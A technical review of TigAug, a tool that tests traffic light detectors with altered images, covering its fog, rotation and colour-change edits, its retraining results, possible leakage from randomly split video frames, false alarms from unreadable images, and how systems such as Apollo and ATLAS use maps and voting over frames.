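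The federal manual on traffic signals allows horizontal lights throughout the United States, but they are unusual in many cities. In *Why Austin's traffic lights are horizontal* (2022), Axios reporters in seven other metropolitan areas, including Chicago, Atlanta and Denver, all described their local lights as vertical. Austin's transport department prefers horizontal lights because they leave more room for tall vehicles and catch less wind.

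Whether a detector's failure on a rotated light counts as a fault depends on where the vehicle will drive. The failure has little bearing on the safety of a car that stays in San Diego, where it may never encounter a horizontal signal. But a car sold across the country will encounter them in Austin, and a person who had only seen vertical lights would still understand one. For that car, the failure is a fault, caused by a gap in the training data that its developers should have noticed.

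The retraining results fit this explanation, because the detectors could evidently learn to find horizontal lights when trained on examples of them. Adding rotated examples to the training images improved scores on rotated test images by 210.5 per cent on LISA and 118.7 per cent on Bosch, a larger gain than for any other transformation.

But two other causes may have contributed to the original fall. A detector trained on upright lights may find a rotated one but draw an upright box around it. On a small light, that box overlaps the labelled one so little that the light counts as missed, even if the detector gets its state right. Lu and colleagues also appear to relabel some rotated arrows wrongly.

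Retraining cannot separate these causes, because it would correct for all of them. The altered training images have the same labelling mistakes as the altered test images. If a left arrow that now points down is labelled "go straight", a retrained detector can learn to report it that way and score well. Scoring round lights and arrows separately, and states separately from boxes, would show how much of the 63.9 per cent comes from failing to recognise horizontal lights.

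### The errors behind the scores

Lu and colleagues also examined individual images that the original models got wrong. They describe six patterns, three for weather and camera effects and three for edits to the lights. The labels on the example images in their 2023 draft show what the detectors reported. The words in quotation marks are LISA's names for the light states.

| Transformation | Detected in source image | Detected in altered image | Error |
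|---|---|---|---|
| Lens flare | two "go" lights | one "go" light | missed light |
| Snow | "stop left" and "go" | "go left" and "go" | wrong state |
| Rain | two "stop" lights and a "stop left" | the same, plus another "stop" | tail light taken for a traffic light |
| Colour change | a "go left" light | nothing | missed the recoloured light |
| Colour change | two "go" lights | one "stop" light | missed a light that had not changed |
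| Rotation | four "go" lights | a box far from the correct one | misplaced box |

In the snow example, the most alarming one, the detector classified a red left arrow as green, so a car relying on it might turn across oncoming traffic. In the rain example, it reported a car's tail light as a red traffic light, which would more likely make the car brake for no reason. Bosch lists large round tail lights among the objects in its own images that a detector could confuse with traffic lights, so this weakness is not limited to synthetic rain. Rain can make the mistake more likely by blurring a tail light's outline or hiding the car around it.

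The second colour example resembles the errors that MetaOD tests for, because the detector found the recoloured light but no longer detected its unedited neighbour. This example could only have come from the draft's version of the colour change, since the 2025 version edits every red and green light. Moving or rotating lights can still expose such errors, because those changes affect only some of the lights.

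In the rotation example, the detector detected the light, but its box overlapped too little with the label, so Lu and colleagues count the light as missed.

These examples show that each kind of error occurs, but not how often. Missed distant lights could account for most of YOLOv5's fall from 0.615 to 0.422, or many errors like the one in snow could have contributed.

### Retraining on altered images

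For the second experiment, Lu and colleagues picked a random 20 per cent of each altered training set and added it to the real training images. For LISA, this added about 4,800 altered images to 24,200 real ones. They trained a new model for every combination of detector, dataset and transformation, 96 in all. They trained eight more models on the real images plus the 20 per cent samples from all twelve transformations, so altered images outnumbered real ones by 2.4 to 1.

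The table shows the scores on real test images before and after retraining, and the relative gain on altered test images. Each retrained figure is an average over the twelve single-transformation models.

| Dataset | Detector | Real images, before | Real images, after | Gain on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | YOLOv5 | 0.615 | 0.615 | 57.1% |
| LISA | YOLOX | 0.624 | 0.628 | 71.5% |
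| LISA | Faster R-CNN | 0.459 | 0.443 | 115.5% |
| LISA | SSD | 0.315 | 0.326 | 76.8% |
| Bosch | YOLOv5 | 0.283 | 0.292 | 60.1% |
| Bosch | YOLOX | 0.220 | 0.225 | 42.8% |
| Bosch | Faster R-CNN | 0.155 | 0.153 | 65.5% |
| Bosch | SSD | 0.057 | 0.065 | 51.0% |

Scores on real images barely changed after retraining, though training on artificial images could have lowered them. Lu and colleagues report a slight average improvement for all twelve transformations, from 0.3 per cent for moving lights to 4.4 per cent for snow. In their 2023 draft, however, scores fell slightly for four of the transformations. Changes this small may be chance, because the team trained only one model per combination, and two training runs on the same data usually give slightly different scores.

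The average gain on altered images is 67.5 per cent, again the plain mean of eight percentages. It is not directly comparable with the original fall of 39.8 per cent because the two have different baselines. A score that falls by 39.8 per cent, from 1 to 0.602, has to rise by 66 per cent to get back to 1.

The 67.5 per cent also probably overstates the rise in the average score. YOLOX averaged 0.426 on altered LISA images before retraining, and a rise of 71.5 per cent would take it to 0.731. That is well above the 0.628 it reached on real images, which should be easier. The likely explanation is that Lu and colleagues calculated a percentage gain for each transformation and then averaged the percentages. This gives a great deal of weight to transformations with very low starting scores, as in this invented example:

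| Transformation | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.10 | 0.50 | 400% |
| Scaling | 0.50 | 0.55 | 10% |
| Mean of the two scores | 0.30 | 0.525 | 75% |

The mean of the two percentages is 205 per cent, although the average score rose by only 75 per cent. Averaging does not distort the fall of 39.8 per cent in this way, because each model's twelve percentages have the same baseline, the model's score on real images.

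In the 2023 draft, the average gain was 50.7 per cent, and the figures behind it make sense as rises in the average score. For example, YOLOX's gain of 46.2 per cent on LISA would raise its average score from 0.419 to 0.613. The new method of averaging may explain most of the increase from 50.7 to 67.5 per cent, since the reported gains for rotation, fog and scaling are the same in both versions.

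The clearest result comes from the model with all twelve transformations in its training data. For YOLOv5 on LISA, this model reached an mAP of 0.608 across all the altered test images, 46.2 per cent higher than the original model, which therefore scored about 0.416. The original model scored 0.615 on real images, so retraining closed about 96 per cent of the gap between its scores on altered and real images. The combined model also did slightly better on most transformations than the model trained for that transformation alone, so learning one effect did not interfere with learning another. Lu and colleagues describe the results for the other models as similar.

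### What the retrained detectors learned

The altered training and test images came from the same transformations at the same settings, so a retrained detector could do well by learning to handle one particular artificial fog without improving in real fog. If it learned to rely on the colour that this fog leaves in distant lights, that clue would be missing on a real foggy road.

The same applies to edits of the lights. If patching and blending leave faint traces around an edited light, such as an unusually smooth area of sky, a detector can use these traces to find the light. It would then score well on edited test images without improving on real roads.

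The gains for each transformation fit both explanations. Fog had the second largest gain, at 193.5 per cent on LISA and 59.6 per cent on Bosch. Scaling had the smallest, at 6.4 and 13.6 per cent. Scaling also caused the smallest fall, so there was less to recover, and it adds no new visual pattern to the lights for a detector to learn.

Two changes to the experiment would show whether the detectors learned something general or only became familiar with the filters. The first is to train on eleven transformations and test on the twelfth. A detector that improved in synthetic fog without training on it would have learned something broader than one filter. The second is to make the test images with different software or settings, for example by adding fog that accounts for distance. Lu and colleagues report neither test, and only photographs taken in real bad weather could show a gain in those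 conditions.

### The cost in time

Lu and colleagues needed 137 hours to make all 24 altered datasets, an average of 0.88 seconds per image. Twenty-two of the datasets took less than 10 hours each. The other two, the colour-change and scaling datasets for LISA, took about 30 hours each.

Training was much slower. The eight original models and the 96 models retrained on one transformation each took 1,464 hours in total on a server with four graphics cards, or about 14 hours per model. That is 61 days if they ran one after another. YOLOv5 took less than 10 hours and Faster R-CNN more than 30. Retraining took 12.35 per cent longer than training the original model, which suggests that Lu and colleagues retrained from scratch each time instead of continuing from the trained network. Retraining with all twelve transformations took 36 hours on average.

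A developer with one detector would need only a small part of this time. Testing without retraining requires only the altered test images, which make up a sixth of the total and would take about 23 hours to generate. One retraining run with all twelve transformations adds a day and a half. By comparison, labelling the roughly 560,000 altered images by hand at one minute each would take more than 9,000 hours.

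### Frames from the same video

LISA consists of video, and so does a large part of Bosch. Dataset Ninja lists 22,481 images from 23 minutes and 25 seconds of LISA test drives, or 16 images per second. Bosch labelled every frame of its test video, which runs at about 15 frames per second. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car moves less than a metre between consecutive frames, and while it waits at a red light, the frames are almost identical.

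This matters for the split into training and test images, because if each frame is assigned at random, most test images will have near-duplicates in the training set, and a detector can score well by memorising the junction. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2025) warn in *D-LeDe* that random splits of such footage can make results for automotive perception systems look too good. Lu and colleagues removed duplicate images, but probably not near-duplicates. Their LISA total implies that, after excluding images without lights, they removed at most about 125 duplicates, while half a minute at a red light produces 480 frames.

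Lu and colleagues give only the 4:1:1 split ratio and do not say whether they kept the frames of each video together. They cannot have used the official splits, because their training sets are larger than the official ones. Bosch's official training set has 5,093 images, but four sixths of 10,300 is about 6,900, so at least 1,700 of their training images must come from Bosch's official test video. LISA's official training set has 20,535 images, so at least 3,600 of their 24,200 training images must come from the official test drives.

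This does not prove that they split the data at random, because they could have assigned whole videos to training in a different way. But a random split would have serious effects. For a frame in the middle of a video, the frames just before and just after it would each have a two-thirds chance of being in the training set. The chance that at least one of them is there would be

1 − (1/3)² = 8/9, or 89 per cent.

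An experiment on LISA shows how much similar footage can help. In *Evaluating State-of-the-art Object Detector on Challenging Traffic Light Data*, Jensen, Nasrollahi and Moeslund (2017) trained YOLOv2, an earlier version of YOLO, and tested it on one of LISA's daytime drives. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Training images | Area under the curve |
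|---|---|
| 14,025 frames from LISA's daytime training clips | 58.3% |
| The same clips plus 6,894 frames from another LISA test drive | 90.49% |

The second model also trained on images at varying sizes, but this changed the result only slightly in most of the paper's comparisons. Adding 11,179 frames from Paris instead of the second San Diego drive helped far less. That San Diego drive was separate from the test drive, so the 32-point gain came from footage that was only similar to the test footage. Frames from the test drive itself could help even more.

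The scores in TigAug's experiment are also weak evidence of a random split, which would make the test easier. YOLOX reached 0.624 on Lu and colleagues' LISA test images, close to the upper limit of 0.65 that Polley and colleagues found on the official test images with a more lenient version of mAP. Differences in models, training data and lists of states could also explain why the two scores are so close.

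A random split would affect the two experiments differently. In the first, it would raise the scores on real images, because the detector would have been trained on nearly identical ones. Altered images would look less like those it had memorized, so part of the fall in mAP could come from this difference instead of a weakness that drivers would encounter at a new junction.

In the second experiment, it would also make retraining look better than it is. Lu and colleagues made the altered test images only from test images, so no altered copy of a test image could enter the training set. But an altered copy of the neighbouring frame could. With a random split, a given frame would have a chance of 2/3 × 0.2, or about 13 per cent, of appearing in the training set in altered form. Half a second on either side of a LISA test frame contains 16 other frames, so the chance that at least one of them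 is there is

1 − (1 − 0.133)¹⁶ = 0.90.

Nine out of ten test images would then closely resemble a training image of the same junction with the same effect applied.

The TigAug website offers the altered datasets and models for download, and LISA's file names include the clip and frame number. If the released files keep those names, a reader could check whether any clip appears in both the training and test sets. A new experiment could prevent such overlap by assigning each whole drive to one set before altering any images.

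## False alarms from unrealistic or unreadable images

A violation counts against the detector only if a person could still read the traffic light in the altered image and the tester expected the right output. The table shows four ways a test can fail or nearly fail these conditions.

| Problem | Example | Why the violation may be a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden light | dense fog covers a red light and the detector misses it | nobody could have found the light |
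| Impossible scene | sun flare in a night image makes the detector miss a light | no car will meet this scene |
| Wrong label | a rotated arrow points down but its label is "go straight" | the detector may be right |
| Editing marks | a pasted light has a visible rectangle around it and the detector misses it | real lights have no such rectangle |

If the light is hidden or its label is wrong, the test result is meaningless. Images with impossible scenes or editing marks are harder to judge, because a person may still read the light easily. If the detector misreads such an image, it has made an error, but perhaps one that could never happen on a road.

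Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, make a similar distinction for image classifiers. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. An image can be valid without being realistic. For example, a digitally altered picture of a dog can look very odd and still be recognisable as an animal.

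### The check on TigAug's images

Lu and colleagues asked three graduate students to label TigAug's altered LISA images as natural or unnatural, without telling them about the transformations. Two of the students first judged a random sample of 6,000 images, and the third joined the discussion when they disagreed. After three more rounds, the two agreed well enough to label the remaining images by themselves.

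The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

Here p is the share of images on which the two people agree, and c is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random but kept the same rates of "natural" and "unnatural". The students reached a kappa of 0.845. If both called 27.9 per cent of the images unnatural, the average for the whole study, c would be 0.279² + 0.721², or 0.60, and p would be about 0.94, so they would have disagreed on about one image in sixteen. But they had spent several rounds settling their differences, so other people might judge the images differently.

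| Transformation | Judged unnatural | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, overexposure, underexposure, motion blur, scaling | under 10% each | none given |
| Snow, fog | 32 to 56% | the traffic lights were invisible |
| Lens flare | 32 to 56% | flare in night images |
| Colour change, moving, adding, rotation | 32 to 56% | labelled boxes larger than the light |

An oversized box can discolor the traffic light because TigAug cuts out everything inside the box. Suppose the box around a red light includes a margin of blue sky (110, 150, 210). A hue shift of 120 degrees turns the lamp green and the sky pink (210, 110, 150). Poisson blending then forces the edge of the patch back to blue and applies the same correction to the rest, so a nearly black housing (20, 20, 20) becomes dark teal (0, 60, 80).

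The 27.9 per cent figure comes from asking students whether images looked natural, so it does not count false alarms. An image can look natural even when motion blur has smeared an arrow into an unreadable disc, while a green light in a teal housing looks wrong but is easy to read. The students also did not check the labels, so a badly relabelled arrow would have passed.

TigAug made about 435,000 altered LISA images, and the whole check took two person-months. At 160 working hours a month, the checkers had less than three seconds per image on average, which left little time for detail.

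Nobody checked the Bosch images. The lights in them are much smaller and the same blur degrades them more, so the low figure for motion blur probably does not apply to Bosch. Four of the eight models in TigAug's main result were trained and tested on Bosch.

The study also had no real photographs for comparison, so it is unclear how many of those the students would have called unnatural. *CoLT-Drive* (2026), which tests models that predict what a car can do in a given scene, included such a comparison. Raters saw 250 synthetic driving images mixed with 75 real ones, without knowing which were which. They gave 91.2 per cent of the synthetic images a median score of at least 4 out of 5 for both realism and plausibility, and rated the real images slightly higher. The synthetic images had already passed a selection step, so the figure does not measure how often the image generator succeeds.

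### How hidden lights distort the results

Suppose fog hides the traffic light in 35 of 100 images with one light each. A detector that finds every visible light and reports nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.65, so its AP falls by 35 per cent, from 1 to 0.65, even though it made no errors. In TigAug's experiment, fog lowered mAP by 50.3 per cent on average, and hidden lights could account for much of that drop.

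Unrealistic or unreadable images are unlikely to account for all of the drop in mAP. The students judged at most 56 per cent of the foggy LISA images unnatural, but Faster R-CNN lost 85 per cent of its mAP on the full set, so it must have missed or misread many lights that people could see.

When Lu and colleagues removed the unnatural images and tested YOLOv5 and YOLOX again, the original models' scores fell less. They attribute this to the models not having been trained on unnatural images, though for snow and fog a simpler explanation is that the removed images included ones where the lights were invisible. The headline fall of 39.8 per cent comes from the full image sets, so it overstates how much worse the detectors get on images that people find natural.

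False alarms make up a larger share of violations than bad images do of all images. Suppose the detector in the fog example misses all 35 hidden lights and 13 of the 65 visible ones. Of the resulting 48 violations, 35 (73 per cent) are false alarms. A developer checking only the violations would waste most of their effort, even though nearly two thirds of the images were good.

### Why retraining does not settle the matter

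Lu and colleagues argue that testers can use the altered images without removing the unnatural ones by hand. As evidence, they retrained YOLOv5 and YOLOX on each of the twelve transformations after replacing the unnatural images with an equal number of natural ones. These models scored about as well as models retrained with the unnatural images included, both on real images and on altered images with the unnatural ones removed.

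This is reasonable evidence that a few bad images do little harm in training, where a network learns from thousands of examples and the good ones can outweigh the bad. In testing, however, each reported violation comes from a single image, and if fog hides the light in that image, the violation is a false alarm.

On the full altered test sets, the models that Lu and colleagues retrained with unnatural images mostly scored slightly higher than those retrained without them. They take this as a sign of robustness, but some of these test images contain no light that a person can see. A model could score higher on them by picking up faint differences between pixels, or by remembering where the lights hang at a junction from neighbouring frames in the training set.

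### Images that change their meaning

An altered image can be readable and still have the wrong label. Riccio and Tonella measured how often this happens with five programs that generate test images for classifiers. The classifiers recognised handwritten digits, house numbers and objects in photographs. Each program started from an image with a known label and changed it until the classifier gave a different answer. Two people then judged each resulting image, and 220 people took part in total.

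Automatic checks accepted 84 per cent of the generated images as valid, but many no longer matched their original labels. For house numbers, on average only 38 per cent of the valid images still showed the original digit. In the most extreme case, people considered 90 per cent of the house numbers generated by a program called Sinvad to be valid, but only 9 per cent of those still showed the original digit. In one image, a 5 had turned into what people read as a 1, so the program recorded an error when a classifier correctly answered "1".

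These programs search for images that change the classifier's answer, and often the easiest way to do that is to change the digit itself. TigAug applies fixed edits without such a search, so its rate should be lower. The risk increases if a tester tries many versions of an image and keeps those that cause violations, as MetaOD does with inserted objects.

The automatic checks used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. After training on ordinary images, it reconstructs similar ones well, so a poor reconstruction suggests an invalid image. The checks matched human judgments of validity 78 per cent of the time. They often rejected handwritten digits that had specks on the black background but were easy for people to read. They also accepted all of Sinvad's photographs, though people considered only 60 per cent of them valid.

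Traffic lights are so small that a lamp could disappear from an image with almost no effect on the reconstruction error. A tester would therefore have to run a reconstruction check on a small crop around each light, and even then the check would not reveal a wrong label.

### What drivers thought of the violations

Two studies of driving models asked people about the violations themselves. These models predict a car's speed or steering angle from camera images, so the results do not give a false alarm rate for traffic light detectors.

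In *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) present RMT, a tool that turns written rules into tests. One rule is that the car should slow down if a pedestrian appears at the roadside. They showed 345 pairs of source and altered images to 64 crowd workers, with one model's prediction for each image. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how realistic the altered image was and how reasonable the new prediction was, without knowing which predictions had broken a rule.

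Raters found the images fairly realistic, with average scores from about 4.7 to 6 depending on the rule. But for most rules, the median rating of the predictions that RMT had flagged as violations was 6, so the typical rater found those predictions reasonable. Deng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the violations are probably real errors. The ratings suggest the opposite for most rules, but the sample is too small to settle the question. Only 5.36 per cent of the pairs for the pedestrian rules were violations, which would be 3 if there were 56 pairs. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and plan to correct it in later work.

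*AutoMT*, published in October 2025, describes a tool that uses language models to derive relations from traffic rules and image generators to make the edits. Automatic checks then reject a test if the road type has changed, the relation makes no sense, or the requested edit is not visible. Only 40.7 per cent of the tests on German footage and 47.9 per cent of those on Californian footage passed. Most rejections were due to failed edits, with about half of all tests failing that check alone.

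Fifteen licensed drivers then rated the realism of 118 of the tests that had passed. The average score was 3.61 out of 5, with only fair agreement between the drivers (kappa of 0.27). Some noticed that trees had vanished when the generator added pedestrians. In another test, the generator added a yellow light at the roadside and the video looked blurred and unnaturally smooth.

The relation failed in 44.1 per cent of the cases. By the drivers' standard, about a third of these violations were still false alarms after the automatic checks. Some came from the relation rather than the image. For example, one relation required the car to slow down in snow, but the drivers considered a steady speed safe. Traffic light tests largely avoid this problem because people rarely disagree about whether a visible light is red.

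A similar review of a traffic light detector would take little work. The tester could draw 200 violations at random for each transformation and ask people which state each light shows, without revealing the label or the detector's answer. For each transformation, 200 violations would be enough to estimate the share of false alarms to within about seven percentage points.

### Pasting a light back unchanged

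People can judge whether a light is readable, but they cannot tell whether a faint seam has upset a network. A control experiment can. The tester cuts out a light, fills the hole, and pastes the same light back in the same place. The label stays the same, so if the detector's answer changes, the editing is the cause. Running the detector on this version as well as on the source and recoloured images separates the two effects:

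| Source image | Light pasted back | Light recoloured | Likely cause of the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | wrong | the new colour |
| right | wrong | wrong | possibly the editing |
| right | wrong | right | no violation, but the editing affects the detector |

If the detector misreads 20 of 100 recoloured lights, and also misreads 8 of those 20 when they are pasted back unchanged, the other 12 violations are good evidence of a fault.

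A control edit has to leave artifacts like those of the real edit. Pasting an unchanged light back into its original place with Poisson blending leaves none, because the blend reproduces the original pixels exactly. A better control replaces the light with one of the same state, shape and size from another image. The new light comes with its own strip of background, so the blend has to correct the patch's edge and may tint the light, as it would after a real edit. For a moved light, the tester can also paste a patch of empty sky next to the original light to see whether the patch alone disturbs the detector.

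Lu and colleagues report no such control, and older work on general object detectors shows why one is needed. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted objects into photographs at many positions and checked whether the detections of the original objects changed. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, they changed at 20.6 per cent of the positions. When the researchers counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the others, the figure was still 4.5 per cent. They suggest several causes, including the pasted object's abrupt edges and the network's use of pixels outside an object's box. The abrupt edges would be a flaw in the editing, while the use of outside pixels would be a weakness of the detector, and their experiment does not separate the two.

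Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Edit*, ran a similar control for detecting edited photographs. They trained networks on pictures from Nano-Banana, a Google image editor that regenerates the whole picture even for a small change. They then made several versions of 630 edits and measured how well the networks could tell each version from the original photograph. A score of 100 means perfect separation and 50 means guessing.

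| Version | TruFor | MVSS-Net |
|---|---|---|
| The editor's full output | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| The same output with the edited area restored from the original | 82.4 | 98.5 |
| The original with only the edited area pasted in | 71.9 | 92.1 |
| The original with a recompressed copy of the same area pasted in | 49.0 | 50.7 |

The networks still detected the editor's output after the edit itself was gone, so they had learned a trace that covers the whole image. They hardly responded to the last version, which contains only a seam. This is mildly reassuring for cut-and-paste edits, although TigAug's tinted housings and invented backgrounds leave stronger traces than this seam.

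Traffic light detectors retrained on altered images could also come to rely on the traces that editing leaves. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) describes this effect in object detection, where detectors trained on crudely pasted objects learn to detect the pasting marks and ignore the objects' appearance. A tester who adds weather with a generative editor therefore needs a control for the whole image, such as the editor's output for a request that changes nothing visible.

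### Filters and limits based on what people can see

Some bad images are easy to avoid before testing. Deng and colleagues skip an image if something already occupies the spot where RMT would add an object, and they discard weather images that barely differ from their source. TigAug could similarly avoid adding lens flare to night images and tighten oversized bounding boxes before cutting out their contents.

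Visible editing faults are harder to catch automatically. *EditInspector* (2025) tested two methods of finding significant faults in edited pictures, one based on an object detector and the other on GPT-4o. The methods reached a balanced accuracy of 64 and 65.7 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The jury of AI models that Ruck and colleagues used for synthetic weather suggests that newer models may do much better, but a tester should compare any such filter with human judgments on crops of traffic lights before relying on it.

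For hidden lights, the tester needs a limit on how strong an effect may be. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, derive such limits from experiments with about 2,000 people. Their principle is that a change that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the program's either. They applied it to recognising cars in photographs:

1. Alter each image with one of eight effects, such as frost, blur or noise, at many strengths.
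2. Measure the visual change on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure is 1 minus an estimate of how much visual information survives, and it is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image.
3. Show each image for a fifth of a second and ask whether it contains a car.
4. Find the amount of change at which people's accuracy drops significantly below their accuracy on the original images.
5. Test the program only below that limit, and require it to do at least as well as on the originals.

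For frost, the limit was 0.84. None of the 13 classifiers tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, although many came close. In the standard collections of common corruptions, the strongest brightness changes exceeded what people could tolerate, while the strongest frost on ordinary photographs stayed well within the human limit. A fixed severity setting, like TigAug's level 2 for fog, therefore does not guarantee that people can still see the lights.

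The published limits cannot be reused for traffic lights without changes. On a set of tiny, low-resolution images, the limit for frost was only 0.61. Hu and colleagues also measure change over the whole image, but a single snowflake can cover a distant light while the rest of the street stays clear. They leave object detection to future work. Adapting the method to traffic lights would mean measuring the change inside each labelled box, asking people to identify the light's state, and setting separate limits for different light sizes and for arrows and round lamps.

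The limit should also apply to each light separately. Suppose fog hides the green arrow in the junction image but leaves the red light visible. Removing the whole image, as Lu and colleagues did with unnatural ones, loses a valid test of the red light, while keeping both labels penalises the detector for missing an arrow that nobody can see. The tester can instead mark the arrow as optional, so that missing it does not count as an error. Reporting a wrong state should still count as one, because if the detector reports green where fog hides a red light, it has no basis in the image for doing so, and a car might act on the report.

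## From errors on single images to the behaviour of a vehicle

TigAug scores a detector on one image at a time, but a car's decision to stop depends on many images. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers the last 120 metres before a junction in 8.6 seconds, and a camera that takes 20 images per second records the light about 170 times. The car also uses a map, a memory of recent images, a rule for doubtful cases and usually a second camera, which together catch many of the detector's errors before they affect braking. Most of the errors they miss persist from image to image, and a single-image score does not distinguish these from the rest.

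### What surrounds the detector

Fairfield and Urmson (2011), in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, describe a Google system that had mapped more than four thousand traffic lights, recording each one's position in space and what it controls. The car could use this map to predict where in the image a light should appear. Current maps still hold this kind of information. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, presents a dataset whose maps link every traffic light to the lanes it governs.

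Apollo, Baidu's driving system, uses the map before it looks for any lights. According to Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception*, the documentation for version 2.0, it works in five steps:

1. Look up the lights ahead on the map, which stores each one as four corner points in space.
2. Project these points into the images from a telephoto and a wide-angle camera, and use the telephoto image if it contains all the lights.
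3. Search for the light in a region larger than the projected box, because the map, the calibration and the car's estimated position are all slightly wrong.
4. Classify each light found as red, yellow, green or black, where black also covers cases in which no state is probable enough.
5. Correct the result with the help of recent ones.

Version 2.0 is old, but *Moving Forward* (2024), a review of driving software, describes a similar sequence in the ninth release, with a model like Faster R-CNN searching the proposed region. In one of TigAug's examples, rain makes the detector mistake a car's tail light for a traffic light. Because a system like Apollo leaves most of the image unsearched, that error would matter only if the tail light fell inside a search region. Polley and colleagues note in *TLD-READY* that Apollo needs large regions because its projection is imprecise, and that few maps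 include the height at which a light hangs.

ATLAS, a system from two research institutes in Karlsruhe, uses the map after detection instead. It runs two copies of a YOLO detector at once (Polley, Polley and colleagues, 2025, *The ATLAS of Traffic Lights*). One always processes images from a medium-angle camera, while the other processes images from a telephoto camera until the car is within 10 metres of the junction, then switches to a wide-angle camera.

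| | Apollo 2.0 | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | two, one image used at a time | three, two in use at a time |
| Role of the map | limits where the detector searches | decides which detections to keep |
| Memory | a saved state can replace an uncertain one | weighted vote over the last nine detections |
| State still unknown | passes on "unknown" | treats the light as red |

To match detections to the map, ATLAS draws a ray from the camera through the centre of each box and measures how far it passes from each mapped light. It then pairs boxes with lights so that the total distance is as small as possible. Matching each box to its nearest light can fail when the car's estimated position is wrong, because all the projected lights shift together and a box may end up nearest to a neighbouring light. ATLAS rejects any pair 2 metres or more apart.

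This is a generous limit for small errors in a box. The medium camera spreads 61 degrees over 1920 pixels, which corresponds to a focal length of about 1630 pixels. For a light 100 metres away, a box that is 4 pixels off moves the ray by

100 × 4 / 1630 = 0.25 metres.

With the same drift, an 11-pixel-wide light counts as missed at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Part of any drop in a detector's mAP can therefore come from errors that ATLAS would tolerate.

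The map also groups the lights that control the same movement, such as going straight on. Lights in a group must show the same state, so ATLAS uses the most confident result for the whole group. The car then obeys the group that applies to its planned route.

### One missed image and five wrong ones

ATLAS keeps a separate memory of nine detections for each mapped light. Each detection votes for its state with a weight of

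w = c × (1 − a/3),

where c is the detector's confidence and a is the detection's age in seconds. ATLAS halves the weight if the detected arrow or round symbol does not match the map. The state with the largest total wins.

Suppose a car approaches a red light, one camera delivers 20 images per second, and every detection has a confidence of 0.9. The table shows what happens when the detector starts to make errors after a run of correct results.

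| Detector's output | Total for red | Total for green | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| red in the last nine images | 7.56 | 0 | red |
| light missed in the newest image | 7.43 | 0 | red |
| green in the newest image | 6.66 | 0.90 | red |
| green in the newest four images | 4.05 | 3.51 | red |
| green in the newest five images | 3.21 | 4.35 | green |
| light missed for three seconds | 0 | 0 | unknown, treated as red |

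A single missed image has almost no effect, because the earlier detections are still in the memory. A single image misread as green is also harmless, but five in a row, a quarter of a second, turn the result green. If the detector keeps misreading the light, the last red detection soon drops out of the memory, leaving only wrong detections. A long series of missed images makes the car stop unnecessarily, which could cause a rear-end collision, but it does not make the car run a red light.

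The memory also delays the response to real changes. In measurements with both cameras, ATLAS needed three to five detections to accept a new state, which took 103 milliseconds on average. Processing added 81 milliseconds, for a total of 184, in which a car travels 2.6 metres at 50 kilometres per hour. The longest delay was 381 milliseconds. A memory twice as long would withstand about twice as many wrong images, but the car would also take longer to respond to a light turning red.

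Apollo 2.0 offers less protection against a wrong state. Its last step accepts any definite red or green immediately, so one misread image is enough to change the output. However, it replaces an uncertain result with the saved state if that state has been stable for a while, and it changes a yellow that follows red back to red. The documentation is inconsistent about missed lights. According to one passage, the saved state fills the gap, but according to another, Apollo skips the correction step when it finds no light in the search region, so the gap would reach the rest of the system as "unknown".

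A third approach is a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that estimates the light's current state from each new detection and the probability that the light has changed since the last one. *aUToLights* (Wu, Amenta and colleagues, 2023) combines such a model with a map and several cameras on the University of Toronto's self-driving car. Its detector is YOLOv5, one of the four that Lu and colleagues tested, but TigAug scores only the detector's output, while the car acts on the output of the whole system.

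### Errors that come in runs

A vote over several images works well only if the errors in them are largely independent. Suppose a detector misreads 5 per cent of all images of red lights as green. If these errors fall at random, the chance that at least five of nine images are wrong is

Σ C(9, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9, or about 0.00003.

That is roughly one set of nine images in 30,000. The detector could instead misread one red light in twenty in every image of that light, and read all the other lights correctly. The error rate over all images would still be 5 per cent, but the vote would not correct any of the errors, and the car would get a false green at one red light in twenty.

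The cause of an error suggests whether it is likely to persist from one image to the next. A snowflake that covers a light in one image has usually moved by the next, while fog, a horizontal housing or an unusual arrow remains. Among TigAug's results, errors caused by a single drop or flake are therefore probably less dangerous than equally frequent errors caused by fog or rotation.

Both of TigAug's datasets contain video, so a tester could measure this directly by applying the same fog to a series of neighbouring frames and recording the longest run of wrong states for each light. The fog must change naturally from frame to frame, because a new random pattern in every image would produce artificial flicker and make the errors look more independent than they are. Consistent frames matter even more for detectors such as the one by Fan and colleagues, which takes in three frames at once.

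### ATLAS on public roads

Polley and colleagues let a car with ATLAS drive itself through Karlsruhe for 230 minutes. The safety driver never had to brake or accelerate to correct a decision about a traffic light. The team also labelled every image from the first ten minutes and compared the labels with the system's output. Within 120 metres of the lights, ATLAS was right 99.33 per cent of the time, and all the errors were due to the delay after a light changed. Further away, it briefly reported two wrong states when a branch and a post partly hid the light, both at turns controlled by only one light.

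The best detector in the study had an mAP of 0.72 on test images at an IoU threshold of 0.5. This score and the road-test result measure different things, since mAP covers all labelled lights, while the road test covered only the nearest light that applied to the car. Still, the two results show that a detector with a mediocre score can be part of a system that works well.

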